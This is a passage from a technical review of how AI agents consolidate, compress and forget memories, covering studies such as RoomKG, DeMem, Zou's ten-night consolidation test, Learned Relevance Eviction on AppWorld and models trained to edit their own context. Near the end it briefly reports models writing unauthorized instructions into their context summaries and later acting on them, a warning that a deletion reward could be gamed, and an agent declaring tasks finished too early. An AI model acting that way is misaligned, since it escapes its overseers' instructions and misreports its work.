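places, which is less than N only if u × N is greater than R. With 64 people, 16 kinds of object and half of the people following the pattern, merging reduces the need from 64 places to 48. With 10 people, 10 kinds of object and 70% following the pattern, it raises the need from 10 places to 13. These numbers come from two early studies, which reached opposite conclusions about small memories.

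### Two early Room studies

In the 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, 64 people placed 16 kinds of object in 28 possible places. Half of the time, a person chose the object's usual place, such as the cupboard for a bowl. The usual places came from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. Each run had 128 questions, and the events-only scores roughly matched the formula for expected accuracy.

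Each observation first entered a short-term memory with room for one fact. To make room for the next, the agent could forget the fact, store it as an event, or store it as a general fact without the owner and the time. The agent used Q-learning to learn which of the three to choose, and everything else followed fixed rules. If memory already contained the general fact, its strength rose by one. When the event store was full, the agent removed the oldest event, and when the general store was full, it removed the weakest fact.

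| Capacity K (items, both stores together) | Events only | General facts only | Both, trained | Both, trained, with general knowledge supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| 16 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| 32 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 109.1 | 116.5 |
| 64 | 128.0 | 92.2 | 117.9 | 123.8 |

In small memories, general facts alone answered many more questions than events alone, because a fact about laptops applies to everyone who has one. General facts levelled off near 92 correct answers, because the 16 kinds of object have only 16 usual places to learn and no general fact gives the right answer about an exception. This is still more than the 64 correct answers expected if only half of the objects are in their usual places. Early in a run, the agent has seen each kind of object only once or twice,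 so its general facts are still close to single events, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

The trained agent clearly beat both single-store agents only with 32 places in memory. With fewer, it did about as well as the agent that stored only general facts. With 64, the agent that stored only events scored perfectly because there was room for everyone, and merging only made results worse. Having two stores was not an advantage in itself, since an agent that chose at random among the three actions scored 76.0 with 32 places, less than either single-store agent.

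Supplying general knowledge in advance also changed what the agent learned to store. The agent that began with an empty memory stored Ann's bowl in the cupboard as a general fact and Frank's train at the circus as an event. The agent with supplied knowledge never added a general fact; it forgot observations that the knowledge already predicted and used the space for exceptions.

A year earlier, Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems*, had found that events alone worked best in a small memory. General facts helped only at larger capacities, where an agent with ConceptNet's knowledge supplied in advance did best. The two rooms differed in several ways:

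| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10 | 64 |
| Kinds of object | 10 | 16 |
| Chance of choosing the usual place | 70% | 50% |
| Questions per run | 1,000 | 128 |
| How the agent with both stores decided what to merge | Hand-written rule | Training |

Kim and colleagues attributed the 2022 result to a small memory holding too little to learn general knowledge from. This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies deleted the weakest general fact when the store was full, yet in 2023 general facts did better even with only two places.

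The number of people probably matters more. With four places in memory, events cover at most 4 of the 10 people in the 2022 room, or 40%. Four general facts cover 4 of the 10 kinds of object and are right 70% of the time, so they answer about 28% of questions correctly. In the 2023 room, once the agent has seen everyone, four events cover only 6% of the people, while four general facts answer about 12.5% of the questions. By this estimate, events should do better in the 2022 room and general facts in the 2023 room, which matches the results. A larger memory in the 2022 room mostly adds older events, which are more likely to be out of date because people sometimes moved or exchanged their objects. General facts don't go out of date in this way, which may be why they helped when the memory was larger.

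Neither study varied only the number of people, so this explanation is untested. The 2022 comparison also used just one run per setting, so chance may have affected its result.

### Memory as lossy compression

Consolidation is a form of lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a small JPEG file. Rate-distortion theory describes the best possible trade-off between two quantities. The rate R is the average number of bits that memory spends on an observation, and the distortion D is the average error in what memory returns:

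D(R) = min E[ d(x, x̂) ], over all encodings with a rate of at most R

Here x is the observation, x̂ is the version recalled from memory, and d measures how bad the difference is. The theory leaves d open, but the choice of d determines what a good memory forgets. For example, if it matters where a laptop was seen but not when, the best encoding drops the times first.

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) proposed in *Optimal forgetting* that people compress experiences by their meaning. In this theory, semantic memory holds a model of how the world usually is, and an episodic memory stores only a short description from which the model can rebuild the event. In a well-known chess experiment, players saw a position for less than ten seconds and then reconstructed it. With positions from real games, amateurs placed about five pieces correctly and grandmasters placed nearly all of them. When the experimenters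 shuffled the pieces, the experts lost much of their advantage because their knowledge of real games no longer helped them compress the board. Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on different numbers of chess positions.

Compression by meaning also produces false memories. After studying a list of words related to "music" that leaves out "music" itself, people recall the missing word about as often as the listed ones. Three weeks later, they recall far fewer of the listed words but recall the missing word almost as often as before. Nagy and colleagues propose that memory keeps the topic and rebuilds the words from it. In *GENESIS* (2025), a computer model of the two kinds of memory, recalled pictures likewise turned into typical members of their category when encoding capacity was low. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) links more aggressive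 compression in people to more false recognition of new pictures that resemble ones they have seen.

These comparisons are mostly qualitative. They support the idea that people compress by meaning, but not that the compression is optimal.

### When two histories can share a memory

An agent can measure distortion by how much worse its decisions become. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) uses this measure to derive an exact condition for merging. For a question q, a history h and an answer a, let the loss be

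Δ(h, a) = value of the best answer given h − value of a given h

A group of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some answer a satisfies Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in the group. An agent that has only the shared state must give the same answer for every history, so that answer must meet the bound for all of them. Conversely, if such an answer exists, the agent can give it. When ε = 0, merging makes no decision worse.

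Suppose an assistant has to suggest dinner for a guest and knows three dishes. The table gives the loss for each dish and each thing the assistant may have learned about the guest:

| Suggestion | Guest has a nut allergy | Guest is vegetarian | Guest avoids gluten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetable pasta | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cashew curry with rice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken with potatoes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

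The assistant can merge the first two histories into the note "pasta is fine". The note doesn't record whether the guest is vegetarian or allergic to nuts, but the assistant's suggestion is as good as before. Any other pair of histories can also share a note, with a different dish, but all three can't because no single dish is suitable in all three cases. A program that checks only pairs could therefore wrongly merge all three.

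The condition applies to one question at a time, and in this theory the agent chooses the memory state after seeing the question. A query-blind agent chooses before seeing it, so it needs a shared good answer for every question that might come. If someone later asks whether the guest eats meat, the note about pasta is useless. A query-blind agent can therefore merge events without loss only when no future question depends on the differences between them.

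The condition also concerns the worst case. If laptops are on the desk in 99 of 100 histories, the answer "desk" has an average loss of 0.01 but a loss of 1 in the remaining history. The average is probably the right standard for laptops, but it is the wrong one for a penicillin allergy that one patient in a hundred has.

Finding the best way to divide many histories into K states is NP-complete, even for an agent that knows the value of every answer. Practical programs therefore use approximations.

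### Splitting a memory when decisions conflict

*Remember the Decision* turns the condition into a program, DeMem, which lets histories share a slot until it finds evidence that they conflict. In conversations it works as follows:

1. DeMem assigns each question, with its history, to one of K text slots and answers from that slot.
2. For two cases in the same slot, it also generates the answers that other candidate slots would give. Two language models score all of these against the correct answer.
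3. If every candidate slot is clearly worse than the best one for at least one of the two cases, it marks them as a conflict.
4. It splits the slot in two so that the cases no longer share it. If all K slots are in use, it records the conflict but leaves the slot as it is.

With GPT-4.1-mini, DeMem answered 92.0% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, compared with 69.3% for ordinary text search and 76.3% with the full conversation in the context window. The next-best memory system, Mnemis, reached 90.6%. On LongMemEval, another set of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 89.6% and Mnemis 87.2%. Scores varied by about four points between runs, so DeMem's lead over Mnemis is uncertain.

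DeMem also had an advantage over the other systems in this comparison because it used the correct answers to decide when to split. With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, it scored 49.0% on LoCoMo, while two systems that also learn from feedback scored 46.6% and 45.0%. An agent in ordinary use would need some other source of feedback, such as corrections from the user. Occasional mistakes in that feedback may not matter much, since accuracy with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 91.1% to 88.9% when the experimenters reversed a fifth of the feedback scores.

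DeMem split a slot in only 4.6% of assignments, and 85% of those splits separated cases that needed different evidence, but it missed about a third of such conflicts. The similarity of the underlying conversations was a much poorer guide. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, it scored 0.548 at predicting whether one merged memory could answer both, where 0.5 is chance. An agent that merges records because their text looks alike may therefore combine records that should stay separate.

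DeMem limits what the model reads when it answers, not what the agent keeps on disk. It can use the question to choose a slot, so its results don't show how well the idea would work for an agent that must delete its original records before the question arrives.

### Forgetting bad examples before generalizing

Some events are misleading, and an agent may learn better general facts if it forgets them before it generalizes. Subagdja, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Formation, Consolidation, and Forgetting in Learning Agents*, found signs of this in Unreal Tournament, a shooting game. Their agent recorded events during play and replayed them between battles, and its semantic memory learned from the replays how well each weapon worked at each distance. In one learned rule, the shock rifle had an effectiveness of 0.946 at very short range.

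Every event began with a strength of 0.5. It lost a fixed share of its strength at each step without use and regained half of the distance to 1 at each use. The agent deleted an event when its strength fell below 0.0001. From these settings one can calculate how long an unused event lasted:

| Loss of strength per step | Steps until deletion |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | about 1,700 |
| 1% | about 850 |
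| 2% | about 420 |

Without forgetting, memory filled up after about three rounds and the program stopped. Over 25 rounds against a fixed opponent, the agents that lost 1% or 2% per step played better than the one that lost 0.5%, and eventually matched an agent with hand-tuned rules for choosing weapons. An agent that learned directly from events, without replaying them, did slightly worse than the one that lost 0.5%.

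Subagdja and colleagues suggest that fast forgetting removed noisy events before they could distort the rules. This fits how their semantic memory learns. Its rules can only become broader as they absorb examples, so one odd event can broaden a rule permanently. When they tested the idea by adding noise to a recording of 77,350 events, an agent that forgot was better at recognizing an episode from a fragment than one that kept everything. But this test didn't measure the quality of the weapon rules. A smaller memory may also have helped because it was faster to search in a real-time game. The fastest forgetting rate they tried was among the best, so the study doesn't show at what point forgetting becomes harmful.

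### Ten days with a human-sized memory

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested nightly consolidation with Claude Opus 5.5. The model went through ten simulated days of conversation, built mostly from LongMemEval. Each day had 130,000 tokens, about as much as an American reads or hears in a day. Every night the model read the day's transcript and its own written memory, then added, updated or merged items in that memory, which was all it had the next day.

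Zou based the size limit on how much people remember. The memory could hold 15% of a day after one night, but only 6.5% of that day by the tenth night. The total limit for all days rose from 19,500 tokens to 117,000, or 9% of everything the agent had seen. When the memory exceeded the limit, a program removed details from the least important items. It would have deleted whole items only after reducing all of them to one-line summaries, and it never reached that point.

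Zou also used this agent to test a theory of dreams. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed in 2021 that dreams distort the day's experiences so that the brain doesn't learn them too literally, which should help it in new situations. Before the nightly rewrite, Zou corrupted 5% to 40% of the messages with either plausible wrong details or random text from *Moby-Dick*. The results below are averages over three conversation histories. Overnight loss is accuracy in the evening, with the transcript still available, minus accuracy the next morning from memory alone.

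| Condition | Correct after ten nights | Correct on questions that combine several sessions | Overnight loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest messages only, no rewrite | 14% | 0% | 26 |
| Normal rewrite | 76% | 71% | 8 |
| Rewrite with 40% random text | 76% | 73% | 14 |
| Rewrite with 40% wrong details | 60% | 45% | 21 |

Consolidation helped a lot here. Keeping only the latest messages is a weak alternative when questions cover all ten days, but a random sample of the same size would have held only about 9% of the text. The rewritten memory could do better because it dropped most of the wording and kept the personal details the questions were about.

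The agent had a human-like memory limit but didn't forget the way people do. After ten nights, it remembered the first day about as well as the last, with accuracy between 59% and 89% and no downward trend. Most of the loss came from what the model left out when it first wrote an item, not from later fading.

"Dreaming" did not help in any condition. Zou tested whether the agent could apply what it had learned by giving it new tasks that depended on facts about the user. For example, one user only ever had 15 minutes at a time, so a good plan would consist of short parts. After a normal rewrite, the agent acted on 64% of such facts in familiar kinds of task and 53% in unfamiliar ones. After corrupted rewrites, it acted on 53% to 64% in familiar kinds and 36% to 44% in unfamiliar ones. With only 12 facts per history, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the results show no sign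 of one.

The model usually recognized the random text and left it out. In one run, its memory contained 112 notes about corrupted content and nothing from *Moby-Dick*. Wrong details did much more harm because the model stored them as facts. Even when at least one message with the right answer was intact, the agent answered only 40% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 75% after normal rewrites. Zou suggests repeating the test with a learner that can't recognize corrupted text as easily, such as a small model trained on the corrupted days.

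### When the general fact is wrong

In the 2023 Room study, the agent that started with an empty memory sometimes learned that trains are in kitchens, although their usual place was the zoo. It then answered "kitchen" whenever it had no stored event about a person's train, which was wrong for everyone who kept theirs in the zoo. If each of the 16 kinds of object comes up equally often, about 8 of the 128 questions concern trains, and the mistake lowers the score by around 4 points. At a memory capacity of 32, this agent scored 7.4 points below the agent that was given general knowledge at the start. Two such mistakes would be enough to explain that gap, although the time it takes to learn general facts must also contribute.

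Forgetting an event usually affects answers about one person. A false general fact produces the same wrong answer about many people, so a developer can look for it by grouping errors by kind of object. A false general fact can also be hard to correct. For example, an agent that has stored the general fact that trains are in kitchens may treat each train in the zoo as an exception and store it as an event, leaving the general fact unchanged.

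A simple precaution is to generalize only after a second matching sighting. In the 2023 room, a single sighting shows the usual place half of the time, so the chance that two people's trains are both in the usual place is 1/4. If exceptions are spread evenly over the other 27 places, the chance that both are in the same unusual place is 1/4 × 1/27. When the agent sees both trains in the same place, that place is therefore the usual one with a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. But the agent has to keep the first sighting as an event until the second one comes.

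Language-model agents make similar mistakes when they repeatedly rewrite their memories. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, notes that researchers almost never measure this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured it in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had it write general lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated the lessons after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 53% over ten rounds. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from the way the model rewrote its memory.

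Stronger models had the problem too. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents full control of their own memory over 400 steps and tested them on new puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, and Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited at the end, but two of the others finished worse than they had without memory. Zhang and colleagues identify three causes: the models grouped puzzles that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson applies, and drew lessons that were too narrow from nearly identical puzzles. Leaving out the conditions is most like the train in the kitchen, because it turns a rule that was right for some cases into a rule for all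 of them.

Zou's agent rewrote its memory ten times without a comparable decline. It mostly recorded facts about a user rather than lessons about solving problems, and items the model didn't mention in its nightly edits stayed unchanged. Either difference could explain the better result.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write more reliable memories, used a language model to check each update against its source. With this method, 8.08% of updates left something out, 0.14% distorted something and 0.01% invented something. Such checks may not catch a false generalization, because a lesson can agree with every example in the latest batch and still be wrong about later ones.

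Keeping some of the original events lets an agent notice and repair such errors. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping, deleting and merging, the agents mostly kept the original solutions and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge. Agents that couldn't merge did as well as those that could choose. But when capacity is fixed, every original that an agent keeps as evidence for a general fact takes up space that merging was supposed to free.

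## Training a policy to decide what to keep

Fixed rules and forgetting curves work only if the designer has guessed which facts later questions will need. A trained policy can learn this from experience, but it learns slowly, because a harmful deletion shows up only when the agent gets a later question wrong. A RoomKG agent that stores everything it sees in 128 places may delete more than 400 facts in a run with only 100 questions, so most deletions are never tested. A wrong answer at step 60 can result from any earlier deletion, from poor exploration or from an object that has moved. Even when the agent answers correctly, the answer doesn't show which deletions were harmless.

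### Testing the memory after each deletion

*Episodic Memory Reader* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to decide which text to evict before a question arrives. The same team of four had built a similar system a few months earlier in *Learning What to Remember* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2018), and they credit a 2016 network that learned which memory cell to overwrite.

The program reads a Wikipedia article in pieces of 20 words. Its memory holds 20 pieces, or 400 words, while the articles average about 2,900 words. When the memory is full, a neural network scores the stored pieces and the new one, and the program deletes one of them. During training the question is known from the start, so a question-answering model can try to answer it after every deletion, and the network gets its reward immediately. In the test, the question comes only after the last piece, so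 the network must already have learned which kinds of text tend to matter.

| Rule | Exactly correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| FIFO | 24.5% |
| Random eviction | 28.3% |
| Keep the first 400 words | 46.2% |
| Trained, comparing each piece only with the new one | 38.1% |
| Trained, comparing all pieces (transformer) | 48.4% |
| Trained, comparing all pieces (recurrent network) | 52.2% |

Han and colleagues point out that keeping the first 400 words does well because most answers appear early in the articles. FIFO deletes that part. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 318 questions. On a test of that size, the best trained policy answered 19 more questions than this simple rule, and the transformer only 7 more. A designer who had checked where the answers were would have got three quarters of the improvement over random eviction without training.

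In a second task, the program processed video clips averaging 229 frames and kept 20. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so a deletion rarely changes the answer. Han and colleagues therefore based the reward for each deletion on the change in accuracy it caused. If two frames show the same clue, the program is penalised only for deleting the last one left.

Training can also teach a policy to keep a fact that is needed only once per run, if the same kind of fact decides the outcome of every run. Jung and colleagues put an agent with room for four views in an I-shaped maze, where the colour of the starting cell shows which exit is right. Under FIFO, the agent loses the view showing the colour if the corridor is long. The trained agent deleted views of the corridor and kept the colour. It was trained on corridors of up to 9 cells but could handle 200. The training signal would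 be much weaker for a fact like a penicillin allergy that affects one conversation in a thousand.

### Learning which facts to admit in RoomKG

In RoomKG, the agent never knows later questions in advance, even in training. Kim and colleagues trained its admission policy at a capacity of 128 items. For each new fact, the policy computes one Q-value for keeping it and another for dropping it, and the agent takes the action with the higher value. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for every room and object from its links to others. A second network then uses the numbers for the two rooms or objects a fact links to compute that fact's Q-values. The same network is used for every fact, so it can handle five facts at one step and six at the next. The whole model has only 8,339 parameters.

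Q-learning normally compares a decision's value with the value of the next decision, but the next step brings different facts. Kim and colleagues pair the facts of consecutive steps at random. If there are six facts now and five at the next step, this gives five pairs. The target for each pair is

y = r + γ × max(Q_keep, Q_drop)

where r is the reward, which all facts in the step share, and the two Q-values belong to the paired fact at the next step. Since the two facts are usually unrelated, the second term is only a rough estimate of how well the run will go from there.

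Everything else followed fixed rules. The agent answered from its most recently used record, searched its stored map for unvisited rooms and evicted by LRU, so the differences below come from admission alone:

| What the agent stores | Score out of 100 (± standard deviation, five seeds) |
| --- | --- |
| Facts chosen by the trained policy | 38.9 ± 3.1 |
| Only facts not already in memory | 32.0 ± 1.3 |
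| Everything | 29.7 ± 2.3 |
| Each fact with a probability of 50% | 22.4 ± 3.6 |

In the test run with 560 facts, the trained policy kept 224. It kept 98 of 100 facts about the agent's own position and 58 of 60 about object locations, but only 68 of 400 map links. Old positions are useful because they show the agent which rooms it has already visited. Random admission would keep about 280 facts from such a run, so the trained policy's gain came from choosing facts well rather than storing more of them.

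This behaviour could be written as a simple rule that keeps positions and objects, and about one map link in six. Kim and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so it is unclear whether the trained policy learned anything more.

It is also unclear how the policy learned to prepare for distant questions. The best version takes only the current facts as input, not long-term memory, so its estimate for the next step can't reflect whether the agent kept a given fact, except through the effect on where the agent goes next. The policy may have learned mainly from questions that a new fact answered immediately and from the effect of stored positions on exploration. A version that also took long-term memory as input could in principle trace delayed rewards better, but it scored lower, at 35.1.

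Two richer graph networks did much worse, and both scored below random admission. One treats each type of relation separately and scored 13.6, while the other also uses times and recall counts and scored 13.8. Extra information shouldn't hurt an ideal policy, so the training probably failed. Kim and colleagues trained each version for 200 runs and did not search exhaustively for its best settings.

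Training and testing used the same house, with the same rooms, walls and movements. Only the order of the questions changed, so a network could do well by learning facts about that house. The scores show that the policy can handle a new order of questions, but not that it would work in another building.

### Learning which rule to apply

An agent that stores everything, and otherwise follows the same fixed rules, scores 29.7 with 128 memory places and 45.6 with 512. Training the admission policy raises the score at 128 places by more than half of that 15.9-point difference.

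Kim and colleagues trained a policy for a memory of 512 items that chooses among rules instead of judging individual facts. At every step, it picks one of three rules for answering, one of three for exploring, and one of three for eviction (FIFO, LRU or LFU). It learns which answering rule to pick from the immediate reward alone, because answering changes little in memory. For exploration and eviction, it also learns from later rewards.

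| How the agent chooses its rules | Score out of 100 (± standard deviation, five seeds) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained, network that reads relations, times and counts | 47.3 ± 1.0 |
| Trained, network that reads relations | 47.0 ± 1.7 |
| Trained, simplest graph network | 46.0 ± 1.4 |
| At random | 46.3 ± 1.5 |
| By one of three other untrained schemes, two of which use voting | 44.2 to 46.3 |
| Always most recently used, with LRU eviction | 45.6 ± 1.2 |

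The best trained policy beat random choice by 1.0 point. With five seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The simplest trained version scored slightly below random choice, although the same type of network had been by far the best at admission.

Kim and colleagues chose a capacity of 512 because they considered it large enough to reveal differences while still enforcing a limit. But a run has only about 560 facts, so the memory doesn't fill up until around step 91. The eviction rule can therefore affect only about the last nine of 100 answers, and even a perfect rule would be hard to distinguish from a poor one. With a capacity of 128, an agent that stores everything fills its memory by about step 23.

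If the gain at 512 is real, it probably came from the rules for answering and exploring, which start to matter much earlier in the run. This experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an agent can learn to forget well.

### Learning from what the agent used later

Learned Relevance Eviction, the small trained program that Lia and Mazumder tested on AppWorld, needs no reward. It learns from logs in four steps:

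1. An agent works through 90 training tasks with its full history.
2. A program marks a step as relevant if it introduced an identifier, such as an access token, that at least three later steps used again.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict this mark from ten features that are available when the step happens. They include the step's length, the number of digits, whether it contains code or an error message, and how similar it is to the previous step.
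4. In use, when the history grows too long, the program scores the older steps and keeps some of them word for word.

The score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

where x is the list of features and θ the list of learned weights. The program should choose the steps with the highest total p whose combined length stays within the budget, which is a knapsack problem. It approximates the solution by taking steps in order of p per token and skipping any that no longer fit. This is fast but can go wrong. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a step with p = 0.2 and 200 tokens ranks ahead of one with p = 0.9 and 1,900 tokens. After taking the short one, the program has no room for the long one.

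The threshold of three later uses is a compromise. Counting every identifier that was used again even once would mark 81% of the steps as relevant, which gives little guidance on what to delete. Requiring three uses marks 43%.

Lia and Mazumder tested the program with GPT-4.1-mini on 168 new tasks. With learned eviction, the agent had its last five steps plus up to 2,048 tokens of older history. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed:

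| Policy | All 168 | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 44.0 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Learned Relevance Eviction | 41.1 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Recency | 34.5 | 59.6 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 30.6 |
| Summaries by a language model | 26.2 | 57.9 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |

Overall, learned eviction performed almost as well as keeping the full history, but the comparison with the other two policies favored it. The recency policy kept only the last five steps, so it had up to 2,048 fewer tokens. A fairer comparison would have let it fill those tokens with the next most recent steps. The summarizing policy kept only the last step in full. When Lia and Mazumder let it keep five, it completed 35.4% of the medium tasks, and over three seeds the difference from learned eviction was within the noise. It still needed about three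 extra language model calls per task, while learned eviction needs none.

On the hardest tasks, the agent completed 9 with learned eviction and 11 with recency, a difference that could be chance. With the full history, it completed 20. A better choice of steps helps only a little if the details a task needs don't fit into the budget. On the medium tasks, success rose from 27.1% with a budget of 1,024 tokens to 41.7% with 3,072.

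The weights also worked for another model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 29.2% of the medium tasks, compared with 10.4% with recency and 45.8% with the full history. Retraining the program on Gemini's logs gave the same 29.2%.

### Why a summary can lose the one detail that matters

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request $28 from a roommate on Venmo, a payment app. When it logs in, the app returns an access token, a long string of random characters that every later call to the app must include. The summary "Logged in to Venmo" describes that step accurately but omits the token, so the agent can't use it to request the money. The agent can't shorten a random string, so it must keep the whole token or log in again.

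With learned eviction, the agent kept the login step word for word and finished in 18 steps. With summaries, it spent 34 of its 49 steps on logging in and handling tokens. With recency, it spent 33 steps on the same work because the login repeatedly dropped out of the last five steps. Another task, making a Spotify playlist from songs in a note, had similar results because the agent needed the tokens for two apps and the exact list of songs.

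Lia and Mazumder also list 14 tasks that the agent completed only with learned eviction. Luck or distraction by old text, rather than lost details, must explain some of these results, because the agent also failed the tasks with the full history, where every string was still available.

Labels based on reuse miss facts that the agent obeys without repeating. If a user says at the start that the agent must not spend more than $50, the agent may stay within this limit throughout without ever mentioning it again. The label then marks the statement as irrelevant, and a policy trained on such examples learns to delete statements like it. Lia and Mazumder acknowledge this problem. Pinning would protect such constraints.

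A label that works for one kind of history may also fail for another. Training on identifiers that agents reused was little better than chance for finding the relevant parts of conversations, so Lia and Mazumder instead labeled messages in conversations by whether they shared enough words with the answer to a later question. They also trained a version on the benchmarks' own lists of relevant passages. On LoCoMo, when each method could keep 20% of the messages, that version scored 0.177 for word overlap with the right answer, compared with 0.100 for keeping the most recent messages.

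On LongMemEval, however, an untrained rule did better than the trained version. It kept the sessions whose vocabulary was most typical of the whole history, and the agent answered 33.8% of questions correctly, compared with 29.6% with the trained version. On LoCoMo, the untrained rule scored 0.081, below the recency baseline.

### Training language models to edit their own context

A language model can rewrite text, whereas a separate scoring program can only keep or delete it. Since 2025, researchers have trained models to do this rewriting during a task. In *Editing as Language*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added 70 special tokens to a model's vocabulary. Some are addresses for blocks of text in the context window, and others are commands for the surrounding software to delete a block, replace it with shorter text or add a note. For example, the model can delete a file it has finished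 with and reduce a long test log to the one line with the error.

The training examples come from about 180,000 recorded runs on programming and terminal tasks. A language model that serves as the first teacher reads a whole run and decides when the agent stopped needing each block. It has to name the event that ended the block's use, such as a newer version of the same file, and otherwise the block stays. A program then looks for rare strings from the block, such as paths and line numbers, in later actions. The agent may edit the block only after

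max(step of the event named by the teacher, last step in which a rare string reappears)

so the string check can postpone a deletion but never bring one forward. It protects exact details in much the same way as the reuse labels, while the default of keeping a block protects information that leaves no such trace.

To keep hindsight out of the examples, a second teacher writes the edits and sees only what the agent could see at that moment. Suppose the agent finds out at step 30 that a bug is in the file parser. A teacher that has read the whole run might summarize step 10 as "the bug is in the parser", and the model would learn to write conclusions before it has evidence for them. When Deng and colleagues had a single teacher do both jobs, 30% of 40 runs had at least one summary that contained such future information. With two teachers, the share fell to 5%, though 37.5% of the runs still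 had at least one faulty edit of some kind.

They tested the method on four sets of programming and terminal tasks:

| Model and method | Average success | Tokens per task (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, automatic summaries | 48.3% | 7.76 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, trained to edit through tool calls | 47.3% | 7.29 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, trained to edit with special tokens | 53.9% | 4.96 |
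| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, automatic summaries | 52.4% | 4.21 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained to edit with special tokens | 56.9% | 3.57 |

The models with automatic summaries had no extra training, whereas the others were also trained on the recorded actions, which could have made them better at the tasks themselves. The version with tool calls had the same training and didn't improve, so this training is less likely to explain the gains. A model trained on the same runs without any edits would have settled the question. Surprisingly, the same edits helped when made with special tokens but not when made with tool calls.

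Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, gave the model more freedom and less guidance. Their software mirrors the context window in a file that the model can edit with ordinary shell commands. In one run, a model wrote its own function for shortening old search results and used it 37 times.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on research questions. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes every decision in the more successful attempts more likely, whether or not that decision helped. This is again the problem of late and shared reward. Rewarding the model for deleting text would give faster feedback, but Shao and colleagues warn that it could lead the model to delete important information just to earn the reward. Instead, they add a bonus for efficiency:

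bonus = (average cost of the successful attempts − cost of this attempt) / average cost of the successful attempts

The bonus depends on how much computation the model uses, and the training limits it to between −1 and 1. An unsuccessful attempt gets no bonus, so the model can't earn one by emptying its context and failing with little computation.

| Method on BrowseComp-Plus | Correct before training | Correct after training | Computation per question after training (10^15 operations) |
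| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 34.7% | 42.1% | 2.19 |
| Free editing | 28.8% | 42.5% | 1.34 |

Before training, this small model did worse with free editing than with summaries. Training removed the gap, and editing then produced about as many correct answers as summaries while using 39% less computation.

Other systems leave more of the procedure fixed, according to Shao and colleagues. MEM1 rewrites its memory at every turn and learns what to carry over. AutoCompact learns when to summarize, and AgentFold, from 2025, learns from examples how to condense earlier steps. Training can also help manage the key-value cache, as in TRIM-KV (2025), which Lia and Mazumder describe. TRIM-KV gives each token a learned retention score when the model first processes it. The score decreases over time, and the cache evicts tokens to stay within its size limit. TRIM-KV requires access to the model's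 internals, while a separate scoring program works with any model whose logs are available.

A model that edits its context can also change its own instructions. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 on models that wrote unauthorized instructions into summaries of their context and later acted on them. A program that only selects existing text can't add instructions, although it can keep harmful ones already there.

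### Choosing between rewards, logs and fixed rules

A fixed rule is the best place to start because it takes almost no effort to try and shows how much room is left for a trained policy to improve. In the Wikipedia task, checking where the answers were would have shown that keeping the first 400 words was a good policy. If a trained policy follows a simple pattern, as in RoomKG, a designer can try replacing it with a rule that is easier to inspect.

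Logs are good training data when the agent's work depends on exact strings that it uses repeatedly, as in AppWorld, where logs from ninety tasks were enough to train a useful program. The logs should come from runs that kept the full history, because an agent can't show that it needed something later if it had already deleted it. Important facts that are rarely mentioned need their own pins or labels.

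Training with rewards is worth the extra resources when an agent can repeat a task many times and the result often depends on good memory. Rewards can also capture needs that don't appear in a log, such as a spending limit that the agent obeys without mentioning it, but only if the reward depends on obeying it. Training the RoomKG admission policy took 20,000 steps in a small simulated house. The same number of steps with a large language model would require far more computation, and a single reward at the end of a long task provides even less information about the effect of any one deletion.

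Training a policy to decide what to keep doesn't help if the agent fails for reasons other than forgetting. DeepSeek-V3 completed 22.9% of AppWorld's medium tasks whether it used the full history, summaries or learned eviction. It usually failed because it declared the task finished too early.

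## Removing outdated and wrong records

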